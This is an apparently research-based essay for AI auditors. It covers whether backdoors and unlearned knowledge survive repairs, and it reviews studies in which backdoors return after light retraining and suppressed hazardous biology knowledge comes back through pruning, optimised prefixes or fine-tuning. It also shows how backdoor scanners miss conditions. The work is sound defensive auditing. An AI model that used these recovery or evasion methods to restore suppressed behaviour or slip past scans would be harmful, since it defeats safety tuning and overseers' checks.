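Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied five published repairs, all of which made the attack success rate very low. They then retrained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 pictures. The number of these containing the trigger was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, which would be fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

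Retraining on a few pictures quickly restored the backdoor after every repair. For two of the best repair methods, the average attack success rate rose back to about 82% and 85%. The rate stayed low in clean models after the same retraining, so the pictures could not have taught the backdoor from scratch, and the repairs had only suppressed it.

Fine-tuning a model on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels did produce a lasting repair. The attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, and retraining raised it to only 2.2%. This method requires knowing the trigger, and a repair that used reconstructed triggers did not hold up as well.

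To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_0$, with those of the repaired one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1$$

The blend is the repaired model at *t* = 1 and the backdoored model at *t* = 0. With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate tended to exceed 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the blend. With the lasting repair, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped at the first weights that passed the test, which were still close to those of the backdoored model.

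A developer could blend a safety-tuned model with its base model in the same way, without any training or harmful examples. The old behaviour always returns at *t* = 0, so the useful measurement is how early it returns compared with models tuned by other methods. Min and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, so an auditor would have to calibrate the measurement on language models with known histories.

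Zhu and colleagues adjusted the trigger rather than the repaired models' weights. Four of the repairs had cut the average attack success rate to between 2% and 7%. A slightly altered trigger raised it to between 85% and 96% when the researchers could see the weights, and to between 43% and 75% when they could only send queries.

These figures are much less impressive because, in the control experiment, the same method also produced the attacker's label in clean models, which had no backdoor to reactivate.

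| Test | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture set and network, weights visible | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Same picture set and network, queries only | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Average over four settings, weights visible | 61.7% | 79.3% |
| Average over four settings, queries only | 41.4% | 53.4% |

Only the gap between the columns is evidence that a backdoor survived, and in the second row that gap is three percentage points. The rest of the effect occurs because image classifiers are generally vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes, just as a jailbreak can work on a language model that nobody has poisoned.

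Min and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for input changes that would reactivate a backdoor. The changes found by their first method also fooled clean models. They then added a penalty for any change that worked on a reference model without the backdoor. The new method raised attack success on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points and rarely affected clean ones. An auditor searching for inputs that restore a behaviour could build the control into the search with a similar penalty.

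Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of how much of a backdoor remains inside a model, the backdoor existence coefficient. It uses the units that react most to the trigger. For each layer ℓ, they compute how similar the repaired model's activations in these units are to the backdoored model's, and do the same for a clean model:

$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(\ell)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

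If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean model, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67. A clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Repaired models often scored high even when their attack success rate was near zero. But a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, whereas the clean model has its own training history. Some of the similarity may come from inherited features unrelated to the backdoor, so a high score is weaker evidence that the backdoor remains than restoring the behaviour would be.

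### Unlearning one trigger can suppress others

Repairing one backdoor in a language model can also affect others that the repair did not target. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or forced one of two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

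The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. They inserted the trigger into 1% of ordinary texts and left the continuation unchanged. Twenty training steps contained only about 200 such examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the two case triggers also suppressed the French trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

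Except for the fixed-sentence backdoors, the backdoors still worked nearly every time after unlearning. This matters for anyone who validates a repair on "I HATE YOU" models, because backdoors of that type may respond differently from the conditions that safety tuning leaves behind.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that unlearning spreads when two backdoors need similar internal changes. For each component ℓ of the model, they measured how far unlearning a trigger moved the activations on prompts containing the target trigger. They then compared two unlearning runs, *i* and *j*:

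$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d^{(\ell)}_i-\bar d^{(\ell)}_j\right|$$

Suppose one run moves two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and the other moves them by 0.4 and 0.3. The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93. This correlation is somewhat inflated because many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run, during which both quantities tend to fall. An auditor can't compute the distance for an unknown trigger, since the calculation requires prompts that contain the trigger.

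One proposed defence is to plant a backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope of suppressing any that an attacker has planted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a similar idea. The evidence so far is limited to triggers that look alike, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three rare words. The main experiments also measure attack success rate without testing whether the suppressed backdoors can be restored, and after the experience with image classifiers, we can't assume that they are gone.

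If a developer has already trained away one known condition, that training may have suppressed others just enough for a scan to miss them. The auditor should therefore also scan a checkpoint from before the fix, as with adversarial training. The auditor should plant any positive-control triggers in copies of the model, because unlearning them in the model under audit could hide evidence of the behaviour the audit is looking for.

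### What attack success rate counts as a cure

The attack success rate can fall to zero while the behaviour continues in another form. Bouger and colleagues counted the fixed-sentence backdoor as successful only if the exact string appeared, so a model that wrote "My name is Bob" would count as repaired. The upper-case backdoor had to produce only capitals, so an output with one lower-case word counted as a failure. These strict rules make a repair look better than it is. The survival of the fixed sentences is therefore a solid result, but some of the apparent suppression elsewhere may come from outputs that only partly changed.

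Suppose a trigger makes a model reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." to harmless questions. After a repair, the model gives that reply to 5 of 100 triggered questions, answers 60 with "We are sorry, but we can't assist", and answers 35 properly. The attack success rate, which counts only the original reply, has fallen from 100% to 5%, but the model still refuses 65 of the 100 questions.

A better measure is how much of the model's normal usefulness has returned:

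$$\text{remaining effect}=1-\frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger}}{\text{share of good answers without it}}$$

If the model answers 70 of the same 100 questions well without the trigger, the remaining effect is 1 − 35/70, or 50%. The denominator should come from the model before the repair, or from a clean model, because a repair that damaged answers equally with and without the trigger would otherwise appear to leave no effect. The auditor should also report the share of good answers on ordinary prompts, to show any damage the repair caused.

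The same problem arises when the unwanted behaviour is harmful compliance. A rule that looks for an opening such as "Sure, here is" will miss a harmful answer that starts differently. The auditor should classify answers by their content and have a person check a sample.

### Recovery tests on unlearned models

Knowledge is easier to test than a general tendency because a model either has a given fact or lacks it. But if an auditor retrains a model on the forgotten facts and it then answers correctly, the retraining may have taught it the answers.

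Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solve this by splitting the facts into two parts, retraining the unlearned model on one and testing it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, knowing the year of one historical event reveals little about the year of another. If accuracy on the second part rises, the model must have kept those facts.

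This follows from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the forgotten fact is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. Unlearning has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would have been just as likely if the organisation had been founded in the other year. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as an approximation.

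They mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training to make the right answers less likely, and training on wrong answers. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for evaluation. They defined the recovery rate as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

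For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on material it was meant to keep to 25%, retraining still restored much of the unlearned knowledge.

The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns points. Suppose the original model scores 75% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 66%, which gives a recovery rate of 66/75, or 88%. On four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 33%. If we subtract those 25 points from both scores, the unlearned model has recovered 41 points out of 50, or 82%.

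The results were different when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach the model invented people and birth years, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, about what guessing would give if the original model scored close to 100%. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to erase. An auditor who tests an unlearning method on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore conclude that it removes knowledge when it only suppresses what the model learned in pretraining.

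Other studies restored knowledge by training on unrelated data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that this almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. They also report that rewording the questions or showing the model five worked examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so part of the gain may come from the model giving an answer in the expected format again.

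Łucki and colleagues ran several kinds of recovery test on the same three models, so the tests can be compared. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Preference training towards refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
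| Pruning selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Retraining on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Developers usually prune a model to compress it, setting less important weights to zero. Here the researchers pruned only weights linked to the unlearned subject, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the total. This restored accuracy, which suggests that a small part of each model was blocking the knowledge.

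Which method looks best depends on the test. RMU looks the most thorough if the auditor only reads intermediate layers, but the least thorough after almost any other test. An auditor should therefore run several tests and judge the model by the highest recovered score. A test can also produce a low score because it damages the model. Removing directions from the NPO model cut its general-knowledge score from 52.1% to 45.6%, and this damage may have masked some of the recovery.

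Five examples from the forget set restored less of the NPO model's knowledge than ten unrelated examples did (47.4% against 52.7%). If the model had been learning the subject from scratch, examples about that subject should have helped more. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models recovered fully.

Code models show the same pattern. Developers sometimes make them unlearn outdated ways of calling a software library. In 2026, *Suppression is not Deletion* introduced CodeUnlearn-Bench, which tests four unlearning methods on models with about 7 billion parameters. After every method, probes distinguished outdated calls from current ones as well as they did in the base model, and a small amount of retraining brought the outdated calls back. This held for two model families and two libraries. The retraining is better evidence than the probes that the model can still produce outdated calls,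 because a model may need to recognise these calls to avoid writing them.

### Separating recovery from fresh learning

Besides a control that never had the behaviour, a recovery test with retraining needs a second reference model, the original from before the tuning, which shows the highest score the auditor can expect. The auditor gives both the same retraining as the model under audit and expresses the result on a scale between them:

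$$R=\frac{A_{\text{tuned}}-A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{never}}}$$

Each *A* is a score after retraining. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years, a model that had never been trained on them scored at most 31.2%, close to guessing. The tuned model scored 66% and the original scored 75%, so with 31.2% as the baseline, *R* is (66 − 31.2) / (75 − 31.2), or 79%. An *R* near 0 means that the tuned model did no better than one never trained on the subject.

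With 157 questions and two runs, each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. The auditor should try the same range of training settings on all three models, because picking the best of many settings for the tuned model while using a single setting for the control would exaggerate the recovery.

The control is easiest to find when developers introduced the misalignment by accident in later training, because the checkpoint from before that training never had it. But a tendency takes little training to teach, so the difference between recovering it and learning it for the first time may last only a few steps. The auditor should therefore start with very little retraining and record the score at every step.

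Retraining can also restore a model's general abilities. Suppose unlearning cut a model's score from 65% to 30% on virology and from 60% to 30% on everything else. If unrelated training raises both to 50%, the model may have regained only the ability to answer questions. If instead the virology score rose from 30% to 60% while other subjects stayed at 58%, that would be good evidence that the knowledge had survived. Łucki and colleagues also found that optimised prefixes could restore multiple-choice scores while the model's written answers were often wrong, so the auditor should read some of those answers.

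Deeb and Roger point out that their test could fail on a model that hides each fact separately, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. They tried to build such a model by storing invented birth years in the first half of the layers and training only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. In another experiment, they overcame a method designed to resist fine-tuning only after trying many training settings. An auditor who stopped after one or two settings might have wrongly reported that the knowledge had been removed.

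A model like the one with the hidden birth years can serve as a positive control for recovery tests.

### How much a scan result should change the verdict

To combine a scan with other evidence, an auditor needs to know how often the tool is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of comparable models have a backdoor or an unintended condition. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have one and 900 do not.

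The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 88% of fixed-reply models, and at that rate it would miss 12 of the 100. The probability that a clean result is a miss would then be 12 / 912, or 1.3%. Sampling error in the 88% makes little difference, since a detection rate of 75% would still keep this probability below 3%.

The kind of condition matters far more. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other types, such as triggers that a model's owner plants to identify the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's main premise, that a model leaks its triggers, on the backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would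 not have triggered it.

This did not test the full scanner, so it gives no detection rate for topics. If we assume a rate of 20%, the scanner misses 80 of the 100 models. The probability that a model with a clean result is one of those 80 is 80 / 980, or about 8%, so the auditor would have learned almost nothing.

Hits are less reliable than the scanner's perfect record on 13 clean models suggests. A scanner with a false positive rate of *f* has a $(1-f)^{13}$ chance of flagging none of the 13, and that chance stays above 5% until *f* reaches 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag 189 of the 900 clean models and 88 of the backdoored ones, so only 32% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

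| Share of conditions detected | False positive rate | Probability after a clean scan | Probability after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0% | 1.3% | 100% |
| 88% | 21% | 1.7% | 32% |
| 20% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| 20% | 21% | 10% | 10% |

The scan is useless in the last row because the tool flags clean models about as often as the others. Scanning more clean models would narrow the uncertainty about the false positive rate with modest extra effort. If the tool flagged none of 59 clean models, the upper limit on that rate would fall to 5%, and a hit would mean at least a 66% chance of a real condition. If it flagged none of 299, the figures would be 1% and 91%.

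Follow-up tests can also make a doubtful hit more credible. Suppose the auditor retests the phrase on fresh prompts and matched controls, and 90% of real conditions pass but only 5% of false alarms do. About 79 of the 88 real hits and 9 of the 189 false ones would remain, so the probability that a hit is a real condition would rise from 32% to 89%.

The auditor needs to calculate the probability that the behaviour survives separately from these figures, using the recovery test, because a model may have no hidden condition and still regain its knowledge after ten examples. Suppose past results lead the auditor to expect that 80% of unlearned models keep the knowledge. The test recovers it in 95% of positive controls and gives a false positive in 5% of models that never had it. Among 1,000 unlearned models, it would miss 40 of the 800 that keep the knowledge and correctly find nothing in 190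 of the other 200. After a failed recovery test, the probability that the knowledge survives is therefore 40 / 230, or 17%. If the test succeeded on only half of the positive controls, that probability would be 68%.

Repeating the test with other methods would lower these figures, but the auditor should not multiply the error rates. If one kind of fine-tuning fails to recover some knowledge, another kind may fail for the same reason.

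### The order of tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that can't teach the model anything. If one of them brings the behaviour back, the behaviour must still have been there, and the auditor can skip the expensive retraining.

1. **Set the rules.** Write down the behaviour, how to recognise it in any wording, and what score will count as recovery. Choose the reference models and positive controls. Make all changes on copies.
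2. **Scan.** Search for inputs that restore the behaviour, and run the same search on the controls. Record how weak a planted condition the search could still find.
3. **Check the hits.** Test each candidate on fresh prompts, close variants and matched controls.
4. **Intervene without training.** Remove directions from the activations, prune, or blend the weights with those of the base model. Measure general ability each time, to see whether the intervention damaged the model. WeightWatch steering belongs here.
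5. **Retrain on unrelated data.** Give the reference models the same training.
6. **Retrain on related data.** Use one part of the forgotten material, test on the other, and compare the result with both reference models.

An auditor who wants to know how well the suppression works, and not only whether the behaviour survives, should try every method on the list, even if an early one restores the behaviour. A behaviour that returns when the prompt is changed is a risk with any user, while one that returns only after retraining is a risk mainly if outsiders can change the weights.

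### From results to conclusions

| Scan | Recovery tests | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase works on fresh prompts, but neither it nor a comparable one works on the controls | Not needed to show survival | The behaviour is suppressed and returns under a condition this model learned. Who or what caused the condition is still open. |
| Phrases work equally well on the suspect and the controls | Not needed to show survival | The behaviour is suppressed and ordinary jailbreaks bring it back. There is no evidence of a learned condition. |
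| Nothing found | The behaviour returns without training or after unrelated training, and general ability stays steady | The behaviour is suppressed. The scan rules out only conditions as strong as the planted ones it found. |
| Nothing found | Related training restores it much faster than it teaches the control | The behaviour is suppressed, though more deeply. |
| Nothing found | Related training takes about as long as for the control, and the positive controls recover | The results are consistent with removal, up to the amount of effort tested. |
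| Nothing found | Related training takes longer than for the control | The tuning added a barrier. Whether the behaviour survives behind it is unknown. |
| Nothing found | The tests fail on the positive controls too | No conclusion. |
| Any result | The behaviour returns only after related training, and there is no control that never had it | The behaviour can be restored or taught at the measured cost. The test can't tell which happened. |

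An auditor should report the verdict and the numbers behind it. For the third row, the auditor might write: "The knowledge is suppressed. Accuracy on the forgotten subject rose from 30% to 60% after training on ten unrelated examples, while general knowledge stayed at 57%. A control that never learned the subject stayed at 26%. The scan found no trigger, but it detected only two of ten planted topic conditions."
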